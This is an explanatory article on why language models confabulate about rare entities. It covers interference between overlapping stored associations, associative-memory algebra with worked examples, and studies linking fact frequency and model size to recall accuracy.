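# Interference between stored associations as a cause of confabulation about rare entities

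## What confabulation about rare entities is, and how it can arise

A language model confabulates when it gives a fluent, specific but false answer as if from memory. This is most common with rare entities, which are people, places, works and things that the training data seldom mentions. One proposed cause is interference between stored associations. A model stores its facts in shared weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a question about one fact also activates parts of others. When the right answer is only weakly stored, part of another fact can score higher than it.

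In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). None searched the web, and all three gave a wrong title. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. According to the encyclopaedia article *Adam Tauman Kalai*, the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and the doctorate is from Carnegie Mellon, 2001.

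Two of the models may have retrieved a true fact about Kalai and put it in the wrong slot when they answered Harvard and MIT. According to MIT's *Biographical Sketch*, he took a bachelor's degree at Harvard and held a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT. But the models may instead have guessed, since Harvard and MIT are obvious guesses for an American computer scientist, and "algorithms" and "learning" are safe words for the title. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in distinguishing these two explanations.

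### What the words cover

Such errors are usually called hallucinations. OpenAI's web summary of the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* defines these as plausible but false statements that language models generate. The definition covers many errors besides failed recall. For example, Kalai and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", even though the correct answer doesn't depend on recalling a stored fact.

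In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation" more narrowly, for confident errors that persist under every rewording of the question they tested. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. They attribute confabulation in this narrower sense to knowledge that is absent, inaccessible or underlearned. The broad sense covers both kinds of error and is better suited to studying causes, because interference from a competing fact might block the right answer under one wording or under all of them.

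Rarity has no sharp threshold. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) had no access to the training data of the models they tested, so they estimated how rare a topic was by counting scholarly works on it. Their topics ranged from climate change, with about 1,200,000 works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Some facts about a well-known entity can also be rare. For example, far more texts mention a well-known scientist's field than the title of their dissertation.

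### From a name to a score

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network has two parts that add to these vectors. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately.

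*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In the early layers, the MLPs add many things associated with the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Attention then carries the relation, here ownership, to the last position in the prompt. In the upper layers, attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. Finally, the model scores each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary against the vector at the last position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

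Geva and colleagues found evidence for this route by blocking parts of it. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention in earlier layers to the words that express the relation lowered it by 35–45%.

They also examined the subject's vector partway through the model by scoring it against the vocabulary as if it were the final layer's vector. For Iron Man, the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The last two are roughly what leakage from a neighbouring subject would look like, though a single table entry is weak evidence.

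Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their account covers only successful recall, and they saw the final extraction step in about 70% of cases. Where facts are stored also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in models based on the Qwen family, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. Interference depends only on facts sharing weights and on their contributions adding up, whichever layers store them. There is some agreement that the contributions add up. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise recent work as showing several mechanisms that combine additively.

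### Keys, values and crowding

The standard model of such a store is the associative memory, which takes a key and returns a value. It holds all its key–value pairs in the same set of weights, so adding one pair can damage another. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces a simple version to Teuvo Kohonen in 1972. This version turns each pair into a grid of numbers and stores only the sum of the grids.

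In a language model, the key is the internal representation of the subject, such as the vector that the early layers build for "Adam Kalai", and the value is the answer stored with it. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in treating the second weight matrix of an MLP as a key-value memory. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes the whole transformer as a stack of associative memories. Each memory returns a sum of its stored values, weighted by how closely their keys resemble the query. Because the keys overlap, the sum also includes values stored under other keys.

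A network's keys overlap because space is limited. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, and at most 1,000 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Representing more items than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some of the items' directions to overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they occurred rarely, it kept more of them, with some interference. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a query along one also activates each of its neighbours at about 0.31 of full strength.

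Load is the number of independent facts in a memory of given size. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a limit for an idealised linear memory whose vectors have *d* components. The memory can hold *p* associations until *p* log *p* reaches *d*²/2. With *d* = 1,000, it has a million weights and can hold about 46,500 associations (using the natural logarithm). Only 1,000 directions can be mutually orthogonal, so a memory near its limit relies heavily on superposition, storing associations along overlapping directions.

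Overlap is the similarity of two keys, which researchers measure by an inner product or cosine. It is 0 for keys at right angles and 1 for keys that point the same way. Hu and colleagues computed a version of this for pairs of subjects in real models. Most pairs came out near 0, but the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky came out above 0.95 in the first layer of all four models they compared. As a result, an edit at that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French makes the model give French for Bukovsky too. Hu and colleagues explain such pairs by related knowledge, in this case that both men are native speakers of Russian. Spelling may matter as much. Another of their high-scoring pairs is "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". In both pairs, the two names end in the same characters, and characters are much of the information available to a first layer.

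The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked for a little-known sculptor's birthplace and scores the correct answer, Graz, at 5.0 and Vienna at 4.6, a margin of 0.4. If facts about other Austrian sculptors add 0.5 to Vienna's score, the margin turns negative and the model answers Vienna. With a margin of 6, the model would still answer correctly. A fact that training seldom repeated has a weaker trace and so, other things equal, a smaller margin. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites an analysis of a single memory module in which both the frequency of tokens and the correlation between their vectors affect interference.

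### Where a wrong answer can come from

Interference is one of several possible causes of confabulation about rare entities. The simplest alternative is that the fact was never in the training data. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a particular person's birthday can only guess, and the guess will nearly always be wrong.

Alternatively, the fact was in the data, but training left no usable trace of it, or only a coarse one. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) reviews the main theories of hallucination, including an argument from data compression that limited memory is best used for frequent facts. A coarse trace might preserve Kalai's field and the rough date of the doctorate but not the dissertation title. Smith and colleagues saw something like this when they asked models for scholarly references. Some references were correct and some were entirely invented,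 but others were real papers with a wrong year, author or journal.

A third possibility is that the model has stored the fact but the question fails to bring it out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about Oasis, yet fail to name Oasis when asked about the club. They distinguish such recall failures from encoding failures, where the fact is not in the model, and measure both from the model's answers. A recall failure alone is not evidence of interference, since the question may be a poor cue. Interference is a more specific explanation, in which other stored facts supplied the answer the model gave.

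Stored associations can produce a false answer that none of them contains in full. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes memories in which two or more stored patterns interfere and the system settles on a new pattern that resembles them but matches none of them. An invented dissertation title made of real research topics would fit that description well.

None of this explains why the model answers at all. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on tests will guess. Guessing can turn any gap in memory into a confabulation, but this account doesn't explain what the guess will contain.

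These causes can easily combine. A model may have stored only a rough version of Kalai's career, filled the gap with a university from another part of that career, and then stated the result without hedging because its training discouraged admitting uncertainty. The three chatbots may also have failed for three different reasons.

### The interference hypothesis

Smith and colleagues give a more specific account of interference than the loose idea that facts get in each other's way, which could explain almost any error after the fact. In their account, the readout for a concept is its own signal plus contributions from all the other concepts, and recall succeeds when the signal exceeds that background. The signal grows with the concept's frequency in the training data, and the background shrinks as the model gets larger.

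This yields testable predictions if we compare facts with equal exposure, meaning that the model saw them equally often and in equally many wordings. Exposure has to be equal because every account on the list predicts problems with facts that the model barely saw.

- **Load.** Take two models of the same size that saw a fact equally often. The one that has more other facts to hold should get it wrong more often.
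- **Overlap.** Take two facts that one model saw equally often. The fact whose key lies closer to other keys should produce more errors.
- **Content.** The wrong answers should be the values of similar or frequent stored facts, or blends of them, more often than guessing would produce.

The hypothesis is false if error rates stay flat while load and overlap rise. It also fails to explain what confabulations contain if wrong answers depend only on how common each answer is for that type of question, regardless of which entity the question is about.

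Frequent answers alone are weak evidence of interference, because guessing can produce them too. Qwen3 8B, one of the smaller models that Smith and colleagues tested, used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Interference from frequently stored names would produce that pattern, but so would a model that has no idea who wrote the paper and fills in a common surname. Intrusions from similar facts are stronger evidence. Harvard is a poor test case for Kalai because it is also a natural guess. A scientist with a bachelor's degree from a small, obscure college would be a better test. If a model kept naming that college as the source of the scientist's doctorate, the popularity of the answer could not explain the error.

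Surveys of trained models cannot hold exposure constant, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own data. A topic with more publications gives a model both more repetition (signal) and more separate facts to store (load).

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated the effects of load and overlap. They trained existing models further on invented facts about either name-like strings or random identifiers. The facts about name-like strings damaged answers that the models had previously got right, and the damage grew sharply with the number of facts. Up to a million facts about random identifiers did almost no damage. In that setting, load did substantial harm only where the new keys resembled the old ones. The models had known the damaged facts well, so the result does not directly test facts that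 were weak from the start.

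## How overlapping storage turns one fact's answer into another's

A memory that stores its facts by adding them together can return a wrong answer instead of the right one, and one line of algebra shows how. In a memory of people and their birthplaces, each person has a key **k** and each birthplace a value **v**, both vectors of *d* numbers scaled to length 1. Each fact also has a strength *q*, which measures how strongly training stored it.

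To store a fact, the memory multiplies every component of the value by every component of the key. This gives a grid with *d* rows and *d* columns, the outer product of the two vectors. The whole memory *W* is the sum of these grids, each multiplied by its strength:

*W* = *q*₁**v**₁**k**₁ᵀ + *q*₂**v**₂**k**₂ᵀ + … + *q*ₙ**v**ₙ**k**ₙᵀ

*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) uses this form as a simplified model of a transformer's inner layers.

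Multiplying *W* by a person's key turns each grid back into its value, scaled by the overlap between the stored key and the queried one. A stored key with an overlap of 0.3 therefore contributes 30% of its value. The memory adds up these scaled values, scores every possible answer against the total and outputs the one with the highest score.

Assume for now that the vectors for the birthplaces are at right angles to each other, so that each fact adds only to the score of its own answer. For a question about person 1, the scores are then:

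- **Right answer:** *q*₁, plus the sum of *q*ᵢ(**k**ᵢ·**k**₁) over everyone else born in the same place.
- **Any rival:** the sum of *q*ᵢ(**k**ᵢ·**k**₁) over everyone born in the rival place.

The lone *q*₁ is the signal. Everything else is interference, and it comes entirely from facts about other people.

### How large the noise is

If the keys point in random directions, any two of them overlap by roughly 1/√*d*, as *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) derives. The overlap is as likely to be negative as positive, so the contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of their number. The typical size of a rival's score is

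noise = √(sum of the squared strengths of the facts with that answer ÷ *d*)

Storing more facts or stronger facts raises the noise, and adding dimensions lowers it. The formula doesn't include the strength of the fact being recalled, so a rarely seen fact has a weak signal but the same noise as a famous one. This would fit the dependence on topic frequency and model size that Smith and colleagues found.

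Cabannes and colleagues prove a more careful version. For random vectors, the memory gets a fact right when *d* times the fact's squared strength exceeds the summed squared strengths of the facts behind the strongest rival answer, up to constants and logarithms. Even random crosstalk therefore produces some wrong answers more often than others, because an answer that many facts share has a noisier score, which is more often the highest.

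The assumption about right angles is also optimistic. Cabannes and colleagues sketch a case in which three facts are enough to cause an error because two of the answers have similar vectors. The third fact adds to the score of a wrong answer that resembles its own.

### Ten thousand birthplaces

Suppose the memory has 1,000 dimensions and holds the birthplaces of 10,000 people, each stored with strength 1 and spread evenly over 100 cities. Each city is then the birthplace of 100 people, and the typical noise in a city's score is √(100/1,000), or about 0.32. The highest score among the 99 wrong cities averages about 2.5 times this, or 0.8. The right city has a signal of 1, so its score is higher by 0.2 on average.

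That margin isn't large enough to prevent errors, because the right answer's score also varies by about 0.32 due to the other 99 people born in the same city. We calculate that the memory gets only 73% of the birthplaces right. The table shows what happens when we change one thing at a time.

| Case | Signal | Noise per answer | Strongest rival, on average | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 facts, 1,000 dimensions | 1 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 73% |
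| The same, for one fact of half strength | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The same, for one fact of double strength | 2 | 0.32 | 0.8 | over 99.9% |
| 20,000 facts, 1,000 dimensions | 1 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 40% |
| 10,000 facts, 4,000 dimensions | 1 | 0.16 | 0.4 | over 99.9% |

Raising a fact's strength from half to double takes it from mostly lost to almost always recalled correctly, even though nothing else in the memory changes. The memory still holds some information about the half-strength fact, because it gets 20% right, compared with 1% for guessing.

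A network that trains its weights can store more associations than this plain sum. According to *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, the plain sum works until *p* log *p* reaches *d*²/8, while the best possible weights work until it reaches *d*²/2. With 1,000 dimensions and a separate answer for every fact, the plain sum can store about 13,200 associations and the best weights about 46,500. In the plain sum, the right answers' scores vary widely, so some are higher than they need to be while others fall below a rival's. The best weights don't reduce the noise in the rivals' scores, but they keep each right answer's score just above the highest score a rival usually reaches, which is about √(2 log *p*) times the noise.

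Good training therefore removes many of the errors in the table without removing the crosstalk. Near the limit, it also leaves every fact with a small margin, so a small disturbance could cause errors in many of them. However, that analysis treats all facts as equally important, which real training does not.

### A famous neighbour

Suppose the question is about a little-known sculptor from Graz, stored with strength 1, and a famous sculptor from Vienna is stored with strength 5. Their keys overlap by 0.3, so the famous sculptor alone adds 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to Vienna's score, compared with a signal of 1 for Graz. With the usual noise on both scores, Vienna scores higher than Graz about 87% of the time.

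The wrong answer here comes from a single similar fact, the one about the famous sculptor. The errors in the table come from random crosstalk, which is the sum of many small contributions, so the wrong answer could be almost any city, though common ones are somewhat more likely. Deleting the sculptor from the memory would usually correct this error, but deleting any one fact would have little effect on an error from random crosstalk.

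An overlap of 0.3 is also too large to be chance, since random keys in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03. Something must have made these two keys alike, perhaps a similar name or the shared profession and country. A larger model may therefore not help. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions halves the random overlap, but if these two keys still overlap by 0.3, Vienna still gets 1.5. The larger model would have to learn more distinct keys for the two sculptors, or store the obscure sculptor's fact more strongly.

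### From frequency to strength

The example assumed strengths of 1 and 5, but Cabannes and colleagues derive an approximation for how training sets them. Each time a fact comes up, the update strengthens it in proportion to the probability the model still gives to wrong answers, so a well-learned fact gains little from another repetition. With 100 possible answers and a learning rate (the size of each update) of 1, their formula gives a strength of 0.99 after one sighting, 4.99 after six and about 9.1 after a hundred. Six mentions of the famous neighbour against one of the rare entity would therefore be enough for the model to give the neighbour's answer.

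These diminishing returns protect rare facts. Suppose instead strength grew in direct proportion to frequency, and the second most common fact were 4 times rarer than the first, the third 9 times rarer, and so on. If the top fact has strength 1, it alone produces noise of about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. The sixth fact has a strength of 1/36, or 0.028, which is already below that noise.

For such data, Cabannes and colleagues show that when facts are stored at strengths proportional to their frequency, the error falls only with the fourth root of *d*, so halving the error takes 16 times as many dimensions. If the memory instead stores only the most frequent facts, up to roughly *d* of them and all at equal strength, doubling *d* halves the error. With random vectors, no weighting does better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Even this near-optimal memory stores none of the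 rare facts, because a rare fact takes as much room as a common one and comes up less often.

Actual training lies somewhere between these schemes. Large batches, in which one update averages over many examples, make strengths more nearly proportional to frequency. Small batches and Adam, a widely used method for computing the updates, make them more equal. In simulations by Cabannes and colleagues, a high learning rate stored new facts immediately but tended to overwrite old ones, while a low rate preserved the old facts but never built up the rare ones.

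Frequency can also act through the wording of the question. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) trained small models on prompts that contained a subject, a relation and some irrelevant tokens. They proved that when there are many more subjects than relations, a simplified one-layer model learns which answers go with each relation before it learns which answer goes with each subject. In between is what they call a hallucination stage, when the model ignores the subject. If asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of a random country.

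Their experiment showed the same plateau with 16 subjects, four relations and eight possible answers per relation. The likely reason is that every relation appears with every subject, so training updates each relation far more often than each subject. A rare entity might stay in this stage long after the model has learned the common ones, but this is an extrapolation, because all the subjects in their task were equally frequent.

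This result is a difficulty for the interference hypothesis. In the proof, the vectors of different subjects are at right angles, so no subject's fact interferes with another's, yet the model still produces plausible wrong answers. But overlap can produce much the same behaviour. Suppose that the keys for all people share a small component, which adds 0.01 to the overlap of every pair, and that 400 people in the memory come from Vienna and 100 from Graz. If each fact is stored at strength 1, the shared component adds 4 to Vienna and only 1 to Graz. When the memory is queried about someone from Graz, that person's own fact adds another 1, which brings Graz to only 2. The memory therefore answers Vienna, as it does for almost anyone whose fact is weak. From outside, this would look exactly like a guess based on how common each answer is. A model could learn during training to subtract the shared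 component, but how completely language models do so needs to be measured.

### Someone the memory never stored

If the question is about a person the memory has never stored, there is no signal, but the memory still returns something because every stored key overlaps a little with the new one. With the numbers above, each of the 100 cities gets a random score, typically about 0.32 in size, and the highest score averages 0.8. A rule that picks the highest score will name whichever city got it.

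The interference is stronger if the stranger resembles someone famous. With the same overlap of 0.3, Vienna scores about 1.5, which is more than the right answer scores on average for a fact of strength 1, so a high score doesn't prove that the memory holds the fact.

Absence and interference can therefore both explain the same error. The model fails to give the right answer because the fact is missing, and it gives a particular wrong answer because of crosstalk from other facts. A confabulation about an unknown person is therefore not necessarily evidence against interference, and an intrusion by a similar fact does not prove that the model knew the right answer.

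*PhantomBench* (2026) found that language models respond to made-up concepts much as they do to rare ones. Overlapping storage would produce this result, because a very weak signal and no signal give almost the same readout. But the result is equally consistent with a model that guesses whenever it lacks a fact, so it doesn't favour interference as the explanation. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about yes-or-no judgements, that a model with limited memory will tend to accept many false statements as true if the true ones are scattered at random among a vast number of plausible statements.

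### States that match no stored fact

A linear memory selects its output from a list of stored answers, so a wrong answer is always the right answer to some other question. Many confabulations don't match any stored answer. For example, an invented dissertation title may not be the title of any real dissertation.

Energy-based networks, such as the Hopfield network, can retrieve patterns they never stored. They assign an energy to every possible state and store each pattern as a low point in the resulting landscape. Retrieval starts from the query and moves downhill to a low point. A low point that matches no stored pattern is called a spurious memory. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) proves that blends of several stored patterns can be low points in the classical Hopfield network and in two more recent versions, under certain limits on how many patterns the network holds.

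*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* describes a network whose energy function has a bowl of fixed radius around each stored pattern. Where bowls overlap, their depths add. Suppose two patterns are stored at −1 and +1 on a line, and each bowl has a radius of 1.5 and a depth that falls with the square of the distance, from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. Halfway between the patterns, each bowl has a depth of 0.56, for a total of 1.11. The network therefore has a low point of depth 1 at each stored pattern and a deeper one at the midpoint, where no pattern was stored.

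The network can blend two stored patterns into a false one even when it stores nothing else, and both originals remain perfectly retrievable. If something similar happened in language models, a model could state each of two facts correctly and still produce a false blend of them, so a confabulation would not be a sign of an overfull memory.

The paper draws an analogy between these merged states and hallucinations in language models, but its experiments are on images. In one, the researchers compressed each of 40 small pictures into a list of 256 numbers and stored the lists. When they decoded the merged states, they got plausible new pictures, though many were blurry.

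The blends were plausible because of the compression. A merged state is an average of a few stored patterns, and averaging the raw pixels of two pictures just superimposes them. If the pictures are stored in a code organised by meaning, their average decodes into something closer to a third picture. A language model's internal vectors are also organised by meaning, so an average of two stored titles might well decode into a sensible title. But a language model writes a title one token at a time, so it could also blend stored titles without a merged state, by taking successive tokens from different ones.

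Merging is sometimes useful. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) argues that in diffusion models, which generate images, spurious states are the first sign of generalisation. It notes that researchers had long regarded these states as damage to recall. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) illustrates this with a small diffusion model. When trained on two data points, the model reproduces them. With nine, the first spurious states appear, and with many more, its output follows the overall shape of the data. This process helps an image generator, which is supposed to produce pictures that nobody has stored, but it gives an error when a question has one right answer.

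### Overlap in trained networks

Researchers have found plenty of overlap inside trained networks, but mostly without studying factual answers. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the overlap between token vectors in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They took these vectors from the matrix that each model uses to score the tokens of its vocabulary. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the model (the length of its internal vectors). A typical overlap is then about 1/√*d*, as in the derivation above, or about 0.016 for a model 4,000 wide.

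This only partly supports the noise term. The vectors belong to tokens the model can output, so they correspond to values rather than to the keys of people and places. An average also hides the few large overlaps that matter for capture. Random vectors would almost never include a pair as close as the keys Hu and colleagues measured for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky.

Liu and colleagues also trained toy models in which some features occurred more often than others. Frequent features got longer vectors that were nearly at right angles to each other, while rare features got shorter vectors that overlapped more. If keys in language models behave the same way, the derivation is too optimistic about rare entities, since it assumes they have a weaker signal but no more noise than other entities. Liu and colleagues tracked the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in general. The loss can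 fall steadily as a model gets wider while its answers about obscure sculptors stay poor.

Overlap affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that exist only because features share space. They propose defining an interference weight either as the difference between the connection a network has and the one it would ideally have, or as a connection whose removal does not make the network's predictions worse.

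The first toy model that Olah and colleagues built represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice from different random starting points, the useful connections matched between the two runs, but the interference weights did not. In a more realistic model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful connections and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not remove the interference. The patterns resembled ones Anthropic had seen earlier in a small language model. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all of these results as preliminary and low-confidence.

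Comparing two training runs can help identify the cause of a factual error. If a confabulation comes from random crosstalk, a second model trained on the same data from a different starting point should give a different wrong answer. If it comes from interference by a similar, more frequent fact, both models should tend to make the same mistake. Agreement isn't conclusive, however, because the models would also agree if both guessed the most common answer.

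Interference may also be less random in real models than in toy ones. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) reports that features with unrelated meanings overlap in two small language models, that larger overlaps go with larger shifts in output, and that some of these patterns carry over to bigger models. Two models could then share a strange error even when no similarity that a person can see explains it. The researchers measured shifts in next-token predictions after deliberate interventions, not in answers to factual questions.

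Kaplan and colleagues measured factual answers, but only for facts the model had learned well. The missing experiment on rare entities would start from a false answer, identify the stored facts that raised that answer's score, and check whether removing their contribution restores the correct answer.

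## How recall falls as facts become rarer

Language models answer questions about common facts far more accurately than questions about rare ones. Interference would produce this pattern, but so would slow learning, since a model may not yet have learned a fact that appears only twice in its training data. Most studies of frequency can't separate these explanations, because they vary only the signal (how strongly the fact is stored), or vary it together with the noise (interference from other associations).

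### Counting documents and page views

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in language models' training data that mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count is a rough measure of how often the training data states a fact, since a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

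Accuracy depended on how often the subject and the answer appeared together. Among questions where they appeared together fewer than five times, accuracy was not correlated with how often either one appeared overall.

Two checks suggest that rare questions are not simply harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Models from the GPT-Neo family also improved most on rare questions when the researchers gave them a paragraph containing the answer, so they could read answers that they could not recall.

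Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether relevant documents in the training data cause a model to recall facts. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web text, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply when the original collection had many relevant documents. It barely changed when there had been few, because the first model already got most of those questions wrong. The documents therefore do cause recall, but the experiment compares some exposures with none, so it can't show why a few relevant documents are not enough.

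Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by monthly views of its Wikipedia page, as a stand-in for how often the web discusses it, instead of counting documents. They tested ten models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions they built covering 16 kinds of fact, such as who directed a film. The correlation between popularity and a correct answer ranged from roughly 0.1 in a small GPT-Neo model to 0.4 in the strongest version of GPT-3.

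On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% correctly, and GPT-3 answered 19% correctly. Some of these correct answers were guesses. When a question had few plausible answers, the models often gave the most common one, such as red for a colour. Probably for the same reason, the models were highly accurate on questions about countries, and popularity made little difference.

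The two teams report different effects of model size. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models improved mostly on popular questions. Kandpal and colleagues found steady but slow gains on rare questions too. Their trend line implies that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on those questions. The results may be compatible if a larger model only lowers the number of times a fact must appear in the training data to be recalled reliably. Greater size would then help with moderately rare facts and do almost nothing for facts still far below that threshold.

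All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe today's models, but the pattern has persisted. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, from early in training, the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicts recall in OLMo, a model with public training data. In *NanoKnow* (2026), accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones, except in a smaller model. But frequency doesn't fully determine recall. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a small model through training and found that it learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times.

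### One formula for size and frequency

Smith and colleagues combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models, counting variants, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913 references. The topics came from six fields, with four per field ranging from broad to narrow. In health, for example, they ranged from "health" to insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria.

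SourceVerify, an automated checking service, looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the records it found. Each matching field raised the reference's score, and each contradicted field lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the paper's relevance to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

For the main analysis they used 16 dense models, which apply all their weights to every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The best fit was

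quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve (or sigmoid) that rises from 0 to 1. Putting three model sizes and three of the topics into the formula gives these predicted scores:

| Topic | Works on it | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
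|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Microfinance loan repayment | 1,341 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A tenfold increase in model size raises quality as much as a 1,600-fold increase in publications does. Across the 384 combinations of model and topic, the formula explains 60% of the variance in quality: size alone explains 42 percentage points, and topic frequency adds 18. Those shares depend on which models and topics were tested, so they don't measure how much each factor matters in general.

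Much of the remaining variation between models' scores comes from differences in training. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, for example, scored 0.32 and 0.05 on average. Within a single family, size explains 74–94% of the variation in average scores, though two of the four families had only three models each.

The kinds of error changed with model size. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, mostly filled in a template. Only 22 of its 215 references were verifiable, and eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Mid-sized models often named a real paper but got a bibliographic field wrong. The share of references that passed on every field was 30% for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion.

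Those corrupted references are the most interesting errors for the interference hypothesis. If the wrong journals or years tended to belong to similar papers, they would be intrusions from neighbouring facts. But Smith and colleagues scored only whether each field matched and didn't trace the wrong values to their sources. They also warn that scores in this range can't distinguish a corrupted memory of one paper from a chance resemblance to another.

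Citation counts provide a second check on the effect of frequency. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those recalled by the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Highly cited papers presumably appear in more training documents, so the larger model recalled papers that had appeared less often in its training data.

Rarity still affects recall in the largest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are so far outside the fitted range that they show little more than how slowly recall of the rarest material improves with size.

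### How far to trust the measurements

The number of works on a topic is only a stand-in for the topic's frequency in the training data, and it also affects how hard the task is. A model asked for ten papers on health can list the ten it has learned best out of millions. The database lists only 32 works on school dropout in rural areas, so ten correct references would be nearly a third of them. Scores would therefore fall on narrow topics even if the model had learned every paper equally well. The citation result avoids part of this problem because it compares papers rather than topics.

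Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. To limit this conflict of interest, the other four authors ran the check on the service and left Smith's ratings out of the reported results. The service's results matched human ratings for 94.4% of 288 references, and it never accepted an invented reference as real. All 17 disagreements were real papers that it failed to confirm. If it misses obscure papers more often than famous ones, its results somewhat exaggerate the effect of rarity. The team has released its data for the open models so that others can check them.

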